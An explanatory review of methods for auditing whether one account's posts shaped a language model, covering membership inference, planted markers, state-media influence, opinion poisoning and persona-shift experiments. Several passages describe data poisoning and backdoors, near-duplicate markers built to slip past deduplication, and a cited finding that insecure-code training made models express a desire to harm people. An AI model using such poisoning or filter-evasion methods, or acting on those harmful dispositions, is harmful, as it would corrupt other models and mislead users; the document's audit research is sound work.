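The test is weak for text that appears only once. In the 2024 mosaic experiment, a single copy gave an AUC of just 0.59, even though the researchers had fine-tuned a small model on fewer than 10 million tokens of books. One post among trillions of tokens would usually be harder to detect.

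False positives are a greater danger. Shilov and colleagues cite an argument that much of the apparent success of earlier membership tests came from differences between the two sets of text being compared. Suppose a model's training ended in 2024, and an auditor compares A's posts from 2022 with A's posts from 2026. The newer posts mention people, products and events that are not in the training data, so the model's loss on them will be higher. The test would then appear to detect the 2022 posts even if the developer had trained on none of them. A difference in topic can have the same effect, for example if A writes about football and the control accounts write about tax law.

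One check is to train a simple classifier to separate the two sets from their words alone. If the classifier gets an AUC of 0.80, a membership test with an AUC of 0.80 is not evidence that the model trained on the posts. Another check is to run the membership test on an older model, trained before A wrote any of the posts. Any gap between the sets there can't be due to memorization. This second check is better at detecting differences in topic than in date, since all the posts are new to the older model.

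The auditor can also check a membership test on Hubble's models before relying on it. The texts in their training data were chosen at random, so the included and excluded texts should not differ systematically. A test that fails on these models deserves little trust when applied to A.

#### User-level inference

User-level inference combines evidence from many texts by one person, and those texts don't have to be the ones used in training. If L(xᵢ) is the tested model's loss on post i and L_ref(xᵢ) is the loss of a reference model, a simple score for m posts is:

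U = (1/m) Σ [L_ref(xᵢ) − L(xᵢ)]

A high score means the model predicts A's writing better than the reference model does. The auditor calculates the same score for, say, 200 comparable accounts and checks where A's score ranks among them. The reference model should not have been trained on A's posts, because that may hide the effect.

Averaging over many posts makes small differences detectable. If the gap between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.2 from post to post, an average difference of 0.02 is undetectable in a single post. Over 400 independent posts, the standard error is 0.01, so the difference is two standard errors from zero. But averaging doesn't remove bias. If A's posts are easier to predict by 0.02 because of their topic, that difference will look just as significant over 400 posts.

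If A is a popular account, the model may have learned A's style from people who quote or imitate A, so a high score does not show that the developer trained on A's own posts.

#### Dataset inference

Dataset inference asks whether a developer trained on a particular collection, such as five years of A's posts. It compares the collection with similar writing by A that nobody outside could have seen. The auditor calculates several membership scores for every text and divides both sets in half. The first halves are used to learn which combination of scores best separates published from unpublished writing. The auditor then applies that combination to the second halves and tests the difference between the averages:

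t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average score in each set, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of texts. Using separate halves prevents the auditor from choosing a combination that fits by luck.

Suitable unpublished writing is hard to find. A's abandoned drafts are probably rougher than A's published posts and may come from different years, so the test could detect those differences rather than memorization. A could solve this for future models by writing 400 posts, publishing 200 chosen at random and keeping the rest private, but this can't be done for posts already online.

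A very small p-value also does not mean that A had a large training weight, because with enough posts the test could detect a collection that made up a negligible share of the corpus. Dataset inference can help A prove that a developer used the posts, but not that they dominated the corpus.

#### Planted markers

Markers avoid the problem of finding comparable text, because the account holder creates the comparison in advance. They generate 1,000 unusual passages by the same method, pick one at random and publish it many times. After the developer releases a new model, the auditor ranks all 1,000 by how strongly the model's probabilities suggest memorization. If training had no effect, the published passage would be equally likely to have any rank, so the p-value is its rank divided by 1,000, or 0.001 if it ranks first.

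The random choice rules out differences in date or topic, but the method has other weaknesses. It can't be used on a model that already exists. It may also need many repeats, since earlier researchers inserted a trap up to 1,000 times, and deduplication could remove them. Shilov and colleagues therefore proposed using slightly different copies. In their 2024 experiment, replacing 4 evenly spaced tokens in each copy got the copies past a filter that removes exact matches of 50 tokens, and the AUC stayed close to that for exact copies. A quality filter might still discard the passages for being strange.

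A marker shows that the developer trained on text containing it. The marker is artificial and much more repetitive than A's normal writing, so the model's memory of it doesn't indicate how well the model remembers A's ordinary posts or how much those posts affect its answers.

### Own posts and copies

An auditor can't tell where a model learned A's most famous line just by seeing the model complete it, because training adjusts the parameters in much the same way whether the line comes from A's post, a news article or a forum. If the corpus contains A's post and 40 exact copies, the post supplied only 1 of the 41 exposures, and the model would probably remember the line almost as well without the post.

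Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's book *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 could reproduce text from only four small parts of the book, all famous quotations that are common elsewhere, including a passage from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. An auditor who had tested only those passages might have concluded that Microsoft had trained the model on the book.

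The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues compared had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both parts contain quotations that appear widely online. Some of those models may never have been trained on the whole book.

These results suggest that a better test is to check whether the model can recall the text around a quotation. Suppose people often quote the second sentence of one of A's longer posts but almost never the third. If the model can supply the third sentence exactly, it was probably trained on the whole post, either from A's page or from a full repost. If its recall stops where the quotation usually stops, it more likely learned the line from people who quoted it. A model that gives a common misquotation a higher probability than A's actual words also probably learned the line mainly from other people.

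The auditor can also search the web and the open corpora for copies of A's posts, then test the posts that nobody seems to have copied. If the model completes these more often than the controls, the developer probably trained on A's own posts. Recall of a hidden marker on A's website would be similar evidence, because crawlers can collect text that readers never see and so are unlikely to copy. But an account holder usually can't hide text in a social media post, and posts without copies are the hardest to detect. If the model recalls only A's widely copied posts, its developer may still have trained on all the others.

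## Testing whether repeated claims change what a model asserts

A model can complete account A's posts without asserting A's opinions in other contexts. Suppose A often posts that a city's new bridge is unsafe. The model recites the claim if it completes one of those posts. It attributes the claim to A if it names A when asked who has called the bridge unsafe. It asserts the claim if it calls the bridge unsafe when asked about the bridge in a question that doesn't mention A. Only assertion would mean that A has changed the model's answers to ordinary users about the bridge.

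*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes a model that recited false answers without asserting them. The researchers removed the true answers to certain questions from the training data of two small models and added 800 examples of each false answer. Both models then gave the false answers to all 55 test prompts, including 11 that supplied the truth. But when the researchers asked the larger model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to check 11 of the false statements, it rejected them all. It also correctly answered 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions and 10 of 11 questions that asked for the same facts in reverse. An auditor who had used only one type of question would have misjudged this model. The models learned only from the answers and not from the surrounding text, so ordinary pretraining might produce a different pattern.

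### Why varied restatement matters

Varied wording helps a model store a fact in a form it can use to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, tested this with biographies of invented people that listed details such as birthplace, university and employer. They trained a model on all the biographies and on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested it on questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, the model could recite the biographies but answered very few of the questions correctly. When each person had several biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, it answered most of the questions correctly.

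If the training text always gives a person's birthplace, university and employer in the same words and order, the model may learn to produce the employer only after the exact words that come before it. When the wording and order vary, the person's name is the most reliable clue to the employer, so the model learns to connect the employer directly to the name.

In a related experiment, some people (the "celebrities") had several biographies and the rest had only one. Training on the celebrities' biographies made the model much better at answering questions about the others, even though nobody had reworded theirs. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities how to store this kind of fact.

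For an audit, this means that people who restate A's claims in their own words may do more to help a model use those claims than people who copy them exactly, although near-exact copies do more to make the model memorize A's wording. A model may also correctly answer a question about a claim that appeared only once in its training data, so a correct answer does not show that the claim was widely repeated. But the invented biographies never contradicted each other, while real people often dispute what a famous account says.

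### Claims that are refuted or come from unreliable sources

A model trained on both a claim and its refutation might learn only how common each one is. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested whether models do better than this. Each problem in the training data appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a random error, so a model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, while models with 3.5 to 26 million did no better than chance.

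The researchers also tested errors that followed a rule the model could learn, and these consistent errors were harder to reject. On one measure, in models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct answers fell from 5 points above the neutral value to 7 points below it, though the models still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the specific error they had seen. An account that tells the same false story for years is probably more like the consistent errors than the random ones.

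Models can also learn during training which sources to rely on. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from a source when other training text confirmed its claims than when other text contradicted them. Evidence against A's claims could therefore make a model absorb less from A's other posts. But this presumably works only when the model can tell that a text comes from A, and people often copy a post without saying who wrote it.

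A model may also learn from text that it can recognize as artificial. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained a Llama model on machine-written documents that presented false facts as true. Before this training, the model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. Training on them still changed its beliefs. This is only indirect evidence about refuted claims, because whether a document is synthetic doesn't determine whether it is accurate.

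The order of a text may also matter. If an article quotes A's post in full and then rebuts it, the model learns to predict the post before it reaches the rebuttal. It then learns to predict the rebuttal too, but may not apply it when someone asks about the subject without mentioning A. An auditor should therefore run separate tests for claims that people mostly rebutted and claims that they mostly endorsed.

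Many recent experiments on source reliability put the source in the prompt, which shows how a model treats text it is reading but not what it absorbed in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users, but simply repeating what the less credible sources said could reverse this preference.

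Models can also follow advice that they should ignore. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions with four options, where the prompt gave the answer of a "predictor" and stated how often it was right. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its answer should multiply the odds of the option it picked by:

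3r / (1 − r)

At r = 25%, this equals 1, so the prediction contains no information. Below 25%, a model should move away from the predictor's choice. Both tested models instead moved far toward it at 25%, and did so even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%.

A model might assert A's claims because it overestimates A's reliability, or because it rates A as unreliable but doesn't apply that rating when it answers. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the Learn2Discern benchmark separates these failures by attaching altered answers to real news outlets with known reliability scores. An auditor can do something similar by asking the model how reliable A is, then checking whether its answers about A's claims are consistent with that rating.

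*The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures media literacy in language models, suggests that models weigh sources poorly partly because they get little practice comparing documents. In training, they often don't see several documents at once, let alone several on the same subject. Adding each document's web address to the training text might help a model learn who says what, but so far researchers have tried this only in small models.

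### Fame and agreement

How often a name appears in a training corpus is closely related to how popular a model rates it. Mozafari and colleagues counted names in Olmo 3's 7.4 trillion tokens of training data and compared the counts with the popularity judgments of two Olmo models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They used 2,000 names of five types, including people and products, and half of each type were mentioned often and half rarely.

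They showed the models two names at a time and asked which was more popular. They asked about each pair three times and took the majority answer, then used the Bradley–Terry model to convert the results into a popularity score for each name. This model assumes that a name with score sᵢ beats a name with score sⱼ with probability:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the number of mentions in the corpus, averaged over the five types.

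| Names included | Wikipedia pageviews | 7B model's judgments | 32B model's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| Most mentioned | 0.408 | 0.450 | 0.509 |
| Least mentioned | 0.101 | 0.283 | 0.308 |

The 0.795 correlation is high partly because the sample leaves out names between the most and least mentioned, and a model can easily tell those two groups apart. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow training data more closely than they follow real popularity. That is plausible, but every correlation in their table is with corpus mentions. A more direct test would also correlate the judgments with pageviews.

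These results concern models' judgments of who is famous, which don't imply agreement. Even a model trained mostly on rebuttals of A would be right to judge A famous. Mozafari and colleagues didn't test whether models accept the claims of people the models consider popular, and they leave the popularity of claims to future work. An auditor can use their method to check whether a model has learned that A is prominent, but has to test separately whether it accepts A's claims.

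### Political opinions in training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, came closer to measuring agreement. They randomly sampled the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open model families whose corpora don't overlap, and used language models to classify the documents. Between 4.5% and 6.2% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. The classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in validation tests, so the true imbalance may be larger.

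For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and the environment, they calculated the stance of the training data:

S = (n₊ − n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

Here n₊ is the number of documents that support a policy and n₋ is the number that oppose it. The researchers then measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting guides. Each statement had six versions, including paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They paired each version with 12 instructions and collected 30 answers to each pairing, or 2,160 answers per statement.

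The correlation between the stances in the data and those of the models averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its main pretraining corpus, so the match existed before post-training. For Pythia it was only 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid.

This is weak evidence of cause, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. Each correlation uses only eight data points, one per issue. The pretraining corpora also had very similar stances (their average correlation was 0.96), so a model's opinions would probably match another developer's corpus almost as well as its own. The study also combined all authors, so the same stance score could come from one widely copied account or from a million people who independently agree.

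### Chinese state media in training data

Chinese state media is the closest measured case of a coordinated source whose text other people spread. In six studies, Waight and colleagues looked for that text in training data, tested the effect of adding more, and then searched for signs of its influence in commercial models.

#### How far the text had spread

In the first study, Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political thought of Xi Jinping. They compared these with 189 million Chinese documents from CulturaX and counted two documents as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively,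 involved copying from each other or from a shared source.

The 1.64% of documents that matched by this standard came to 3.1 million, about 12 times as many as matched a similarly sized collection of Chinese Wikipedia articles. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news domains, though the researchers' list of these domains probably missed some. Most of the matched documents shared only some passages with the state text, often standard official phrases that had spread across the Chinese internet.

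Li and colleagues used web addresses to build their October 2026 collection of state-media articles. They found that state media made up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb's multilingual version. The gap between 0.2% and 1.64% is only suggestive, because the two projects used different corpora and different lists of outlets.

Li and colleagues also found that a source can gain weight because others withdraw. Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rise was sharp at the end, probably because independent broadcasters had started to block crawlers. All state media still made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The share was much higher in some languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Li and colleagues found that state-media articles could shift a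 model's answers about territorial disputes, but they supplied the articles through retrieval, so this is evidence about live search, not training.

#### Recall of official phrases

In the second study, Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 20-word phrases distinctive of state media, gave commercial models the first ten words of each, and counted how often the models' completions closely matched the originals. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as their rate for common phrases from other Chinese web text.

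In CulturaX, only 6% of the state phrases' openings had a single possible continuation, compared with 44% for the other phrases, so the state phrases were not easier to guess. The models had probably trained on the state phrases, but they could have learned them from official articles or from any of the copies.

#### Training on scripted news

The third study tested cause and effect. Waight and colleagues further pretrained separate copies of Llama 2 13B on three corpora, using up to 64,000 documents for each copy. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each model's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the instruction tuning. As an example, the table summarizes the models' answers in Chinese to "Is China an autocracy?"

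| Extra pretraining | How the researchers matched the corpus | Answer after 64,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Yes |
| Government-scripted news | Not applicable | No, it is a democracy |
| Unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers | Same topics, years and lengths as the scripted news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Random Chinese web text without state-media matches | Same lengths as the scripted news | Yes, under Communist Party leadership |

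All three corpora made answers to questions in Chinese more favorable to the government, so ordinary Chinese text can produce part of the shift. But the scripted news had the largest effect, making answers more favorable almost 80% of the time after only 6,400 articles.

The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative because those articles also came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar events. It suggests that the scripts had an effect beyond their subject matter. But the topic categories were broad, so the two sets of articles may still have differed in content.

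The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much, so a small but consistent change could produce it. Waight and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o to rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was smaller when they translated the instruction-tuning data into Chinese, so post-training data can partly hide or reduce what a model picks up from state media.

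Waight and colleagues caution that their results may not fully apply to commercial models. The state media came last in training, which probably increased its influence. The researchers also updated the models with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, and they don't know how closely their procedure resembles a company's. Llama 2's earlier training data included very little Chinese. This made the test cleaner, but it probably also made the model easier to shift than one already trained on billions of words about Chinese politics.

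#### Signs of influence in commercial models

Outsiders can't remove state media from a commercial model's training data, so the last three studies compared answers in different languages. If state media had influenced the models, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one prompted in Chinese and the other in English. The researchers translated the answers so the assistants could not tell which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt to be more favorable 75% of the time. For other questions the figure was 53%, close to chance. When language models did the judging, the figure for questions about China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus.

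The fifth study found the same pattern in questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The sixth covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. For countries with less press freedom, the models' answers tended to be more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues have since repeated some of the studies with newer models and posted the results on the project's website.

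These last three studies are consistent with an effect of state media, but they don't isolate it. People who write in Chinese may hold more favorable views of their government, or may avoid criticizing it in public, whether or not they copy official text. Censorship also removes critical writing, which would shift the balance of the corpus even if the state published nothing. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. They also note that they measured only part of the state's influence on what people write, and that nobody can observe the same commercial models trained without that influence.

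#### Why an account is a weaker case

Chinese state media has high volume as well as wide reach. One of Waight and colleagues' additional checks used more than 7 million articles from Xinhua, the largest state news agency, while account A writes a few hundred posts a year. The match rate can't separate volume from reach, because it counts official articles, copies and standard phrases together.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a critical mass of text, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. An account that posts in English could have consistent wording, especially if people quote it exactly, but it would lack the language advantage and would need text derived from its posts to supply the critical mass. The six studies therefore make it plausible that a widely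 copied account could shift a model's answers, but they don't show that reach can do this without volume.

### Narrow behaviors and broad opinions

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a model shows only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In that experiment, a small number of documents, nearly constant across model and corpus sizes, was enough to create a backdoor. This might seem to suggest that very little text can also change what a model asserts.

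A backdoor links one unusual trigger to one response, and almost nothing else in the corpus teaches the model to respond differently. When the claim is about a president or a vaccine, a great deal of other text also affects what the model says, and the amount of that text grows with the corpus. The backdoor result therefore doesn't mean that a few hundred posts could change a model's politics.

The claims in Graf and colleagues' own experiment are closer to opinions. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short passages favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a new statement favoring the same company a higher probability than that statement with the names swapped. The table shows the results when the passages made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

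| Model | Without the passages | With the passages |
|---|---|---|
| 65M base model | 55.3% | 73.9% |
| 65M after instruction tuning | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 1.3B base model | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| 1.3B after instruction tuning | 51.3% | 54.0% |

The base models shifted by about the same amount. Instruction tuning reduced the shift to about 40% of its original size in the smaller model and about 14% in the larger one, even though the tuning data didn't mention the companies' merits. If this pattern continues in much larger models, an auditor could find A's opinions in a base model but very little trace of them in the assistant. But the largest model tested is tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue.

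The amount of text may matter as well as its share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65M model at a rate of 0.01% and the 709M model at 0.001% both trained on roughly 270,000 tokens of the passages. Their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, despite the tenfold difference in share. This is one comparison among small base models, but it is a reason for auditors to report the number of tokens connected with A as well as A's training weight. The passages also addressed a narrow question in nearly the same form as the test statements. A broad political outlook would be harder to shift this way.

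### A test for one account

The most useful claims to test are those that A made first, few people made independently, and many people then repeated. Specific errors and unusual predictions work well. The auditor should first rule out live search and hidden instructions as far as possible.

Each claim needs several questions, in more than one format, that avoid A's name and wording. For the bridge claim, the auditor could ask an open question about the bridge's condition, a true-or-false question, and a multiple-choice question. Separate questions should test whether the model can complete A's posts and whether it attributes the claim to A.

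The questions should include negations, because some models tend to agree with whatever the user suggests. If a model agrees 70% of the time that the bridge is unsafe and 60% of the time that it is safe, it favors A's claim by only 10 points. An auditor who asked only the first question would think the model strongly agreed with A.

**Neutral controls.** Each of A's claims also needs a control claim that is about as plausible and as obscure, but that A and A's followers never made. Some controls should come from the same subject and others from subjects that A never discusses, much as Waight and colleagues used questions about other countries. The auditor puts all the claims to the tested model and to several comparable models, then calculates:

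E = (T_A − R_A) − (T_C − R_C)

T_A is the percentage of answers in which the tested model asserts A's claims, and R_A is the average for the comparison models. T_C and R_C are the same figures for the control claims. If T_A is 42% and R_A is 30%, the difference is 12 points. If T_C is 33% and R_C is 31%, the difference is 2 points, so E is 10 points. The comparison models may also have trained on A's posts, in which case E would underestimate A's influence.

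The precision of E depends more on the number of claims than on the number of answers to each. Suppose the gap between the tested model and the others varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 50 of A's claims and 50 controls, the standard error of E is 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for an estimate of 10 runs from about 0 to 20. With 200 of each, it runs from about 5 to 15.

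The auditor can also check whether the model is more likely to assert the claims that people repeated most. If so, that would fit the idea that derived text matters, but people may also repeat a claim more because it is plausible, so the analysis should account for how often the comparison models assert it. With an open model, the auditor can control repetition directly. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes a design that varies the share of false statements in continued pretraining, for example from 10% to 100%, and measures the model's preference between a true and a false ending at each checkpoint.

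Finally, the auditor should compare claims that people mostly endorsed with equally common claims that they mostly rebutted. If the model asserts both kinds more often than the controls, repetition may be enough to make it assert a claim. If it asserts only the endorsed ones more often, it has probably learned from what people said about A's claims as well as from how often they repeated them.

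## Testing whether popular posts change a model's persona

A model could reject all of account A's claims and still pick up A's sarcasm or contempt for experts. Tests of what the model asserts would miss this change in its persona, the stable character, tone and attitudes it shows across conversations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, so an auditor should check whether the model reacts to situations as A does, as well as whether it uses A's wording.

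### Where an assistant's persona comes from

A model predicts text better if it can infer who wrote it. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, for example, it must have learned how Obama speaks. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training then brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. They present this as a summary of an existing idea.

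On this view, A's posts mainly teach the model about A. Extra copies should make the model better at imitating A when prompted to, or when a text carries A's name, but they won't necessarily make the Assistant more like A. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a related view, in which post-training builds the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. A heavily repeated account could supply some of those fragments, such as a style of joke. If so, an auditor is more likely to find a few of A's habits than a complete copy of A.

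Research on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, offers some support for this. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions were as easy to detect in the activations of base models as in those of instruction-tuned ones, so post-training had not created these representations. But the finding doesn't show which authors the base models learned them from.

Text about an assistant may also shape how it behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. If thousands of articles say that a chatbot talks like A, the chatbot could start to do so for that reason alone, even if A's own posts were removed from the training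 data. An auditor can check for this with the same false-identity test used for Grok's searches.

It is unclear, even to Marks and colleagues, how much of a model's behavior the persona explains. They contrast two extremes. In one, the underlying model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. In the other, it works like a neutral simulation engine, and the Assistant's character explains all of the model's behavior. *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that the effect of common alignment techniques depends on which extreme is closer to the truth. An auditor can use the theory to decide what to test but still has to run the tests.

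### The "brain rot" experiment

The most relevant experiment on popular posts is by Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* They started with four post-trained models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Qwen 3 4B. They continued pretraining each model on 1.22 million tokens of Twitter posts for three epochs, then instruction-tuned it on 5,000 examples.

The main condition used short, popular posts, each with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. Engagement served only as a cut-off, and posts were not weighted by it. In the first version of the study, from October 2025, the control posts had more than 100 tokens and 500 or fewer engagements.

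The project page for *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* gives results for Llama 3 8B from the paper's first version. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model answered 74.9% correctly after training on the control posts and 57.2% after training on the short, popular ones. The researchers also gave the models TRAIT, a personality test that asks what they would do in various situations. The psychopathy score was 75.7 out of 100 after the popular posts, 33.5 after the control posts and 2.2 for the original model. The narcissism scores, in the same order, were 47, 18.9 and 33.5.

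Xing and colleagues have since revised the paper, and the control posts now have no engagement. With this control group, the ARC score is 72.1, psychopathy is 39.7 and narcissism is 21.9. The scores for the popular posts are unchanged. The revision also corrects the date of the posts from 2010 to 2021–2023. Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026) reports that the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper, but still gives the old date and threshold.

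The researchers then tried to repair the Llama model with up to 50,000 instruction-tuning examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the popular posts. This helped more than further pretraining on ordinary web text, but only narrowed the model's gap with the original on ARC from 20 points to 17.3. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, the gap shrank from 22.9 points to 9. The researchers did not report whether the repair changed the personality scores.

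### How much of the change is due to popularity

The evidence that popularity affects reasoning is fairly good. In a separate comparison that ignored length, Xing and colleagues trained Llama on posts with either more than 500 engagements or none. Llama scored 54.1 on ARC after training on the popular posts and 70.7 after training on the others, a difference of 16.6 points. The difference was 10 points when they selected posts by length alone. In the version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* submitted to the ICLR conference, popularity was also barely correlated with length (0.076) or with a language model's rating of the post's quality (0.065), so it isn't just a stand-in for either.

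Part of the damage came from the extra training itself. Training on popular posts lowered Llama's ARC score by 20 points from the original model's 77.2, but the same amount of training on ordinary web pages from C4 lowered it to 66.6, and training on random Twitter posts lowered it to 66.8. About half of the fall would therefore have happened without the popular posts. The damage also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. With a rate ten times lower, the RULER gap between the main condition and its control shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

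The evidence on persona is much weaker. Xing and colleagues gave no personality scores for the popularity-only comparison, so the changes in psychopathy and narcissism could be due to length. On AdvBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, selecting by popularity alone raised the risk score by 6.4 points, while selecting by length alone raised it by 28.6.

The control posts, which were long but which nobody had liked or shared, changed the persona too. They raised Llama's psychopathy score by 37.5 points, from 2.2 to 39.7. The popular posts raised it by 36 points more than that, so the increase from the control posts was about half as large.

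The scores were also unstable. When half of the training tokens came from popular posts, Llama's psychopathy score was 57.2 in the first version of the study and 29.4 in the revision. The rule for choosing the popular half was the same in both, so replacing the control half shifted the score by almost 28 points. In the revision, the score was 39.7 with no popular posts, 39.3 at 20%, 29.4 at 50%, 74.1 at 80% and 75.7 at 100%. An effect of popularity should normally be more gradual.

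Llama was also unusual among the four models. The table gives the revised results.

| Model | Psychopathy: original | Control posts | Popular posts | Narcissism: original | Control posts | Popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 30.0 |
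| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 19.9 |

The average difference in psychopathy between popular and control posts was 11.5 points, and Llama accounted for 78% of it. In Qwen 3 4B, both kinds of posts reduced the psychopathy score to almost zero. Narcissism was more consistent, scoring higher after popular posts than after control posts in three of the four models.

These scores come from multiple-choice answers. Xing and colleagues defend TRAIT on the grounds that models make decisions in concrete scenarios instead of describing themselves, and that its developers found it robust to changes in wording. But choosing an option is different from behaving that way with a user. Training might also make a model careless enough to choose almost at random. If the options were evenly balanced, random answers would score about 50, so carelessness could explain much of the rise to 39.7,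 though not a score of 75.7.

The popular posts were also angrier and more negative than the control posts, and used "I" and "me" more often. Xing and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain some of the personality results. If so, angry, self-focused text might have the same effect even if few people had read it.

The experiment did not group posts by author. Xing and colleagues note that a badly written post can become popular just because an influential account posted it, but they were interested in the effect of content, not of the author's following. Each post had fewer than 30 tokens, so the popular set must have contained more than 40,000 posts, and an account with 100 of them would have supplied less than 0.25% of the set. The results therefore concern popular writing in general. No one seems to have independently replicated them yet.

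### Separating the author from popularity

A simple extension would be to repeat the experiment with at most one post per author. If the effect stayed the same, it would be due to something popular posts have in common. If it became much weaker, a few prolific accounts may have caused it.

To study account A specifically, a researcher could build four training sets of equal size, matched by subject and post length:

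| | Popular posts | Posts with little engagement |
|---|---|---|
| By account A | Set 1 | Set 2 |
| By many other authors | Set 3 | Set 4 |

Comparing the models trained on sets 1 and 3 would show the effect of A's writing relative to equally popular writing by others. Comparing those trained on sets 1 and 2 would show whether A's popular posts have a different effect from A's other posts. Each set would need several training runs, because one run could give a misleading score.

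The main difficulty is getting enough text. If A writes 100 posts a year of 30 tokens each, A produces 3,000 tokens a year and would need about 400 years to match the 1.22 million tokens that Xing and colleagues used. The researcher would have to choose a very prolific account, train on much less text, or include copies and discussion of A's posts. Including discussion would make the test more realistic, but the test would no longer isolate A's own manner.

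### When narrow training changes general character

Small amounts of specialized training data can change a model's character beyond the trained task. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 19th century. They explain these results by asking what sort of person would have written the training examples. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so training on insecure code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person.

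Training on the same insecure code doesn't make the model broadly malicious if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, because complying with a request is weak evidence of someone's character. By the same reasoning, an article that quotes A to criticize A might affect the Assistant's character less than an unattributed copy of the same words. Researchers have not tested this for quotations, but the possibility is another reason to label copies and criticism separately when counting derived text.

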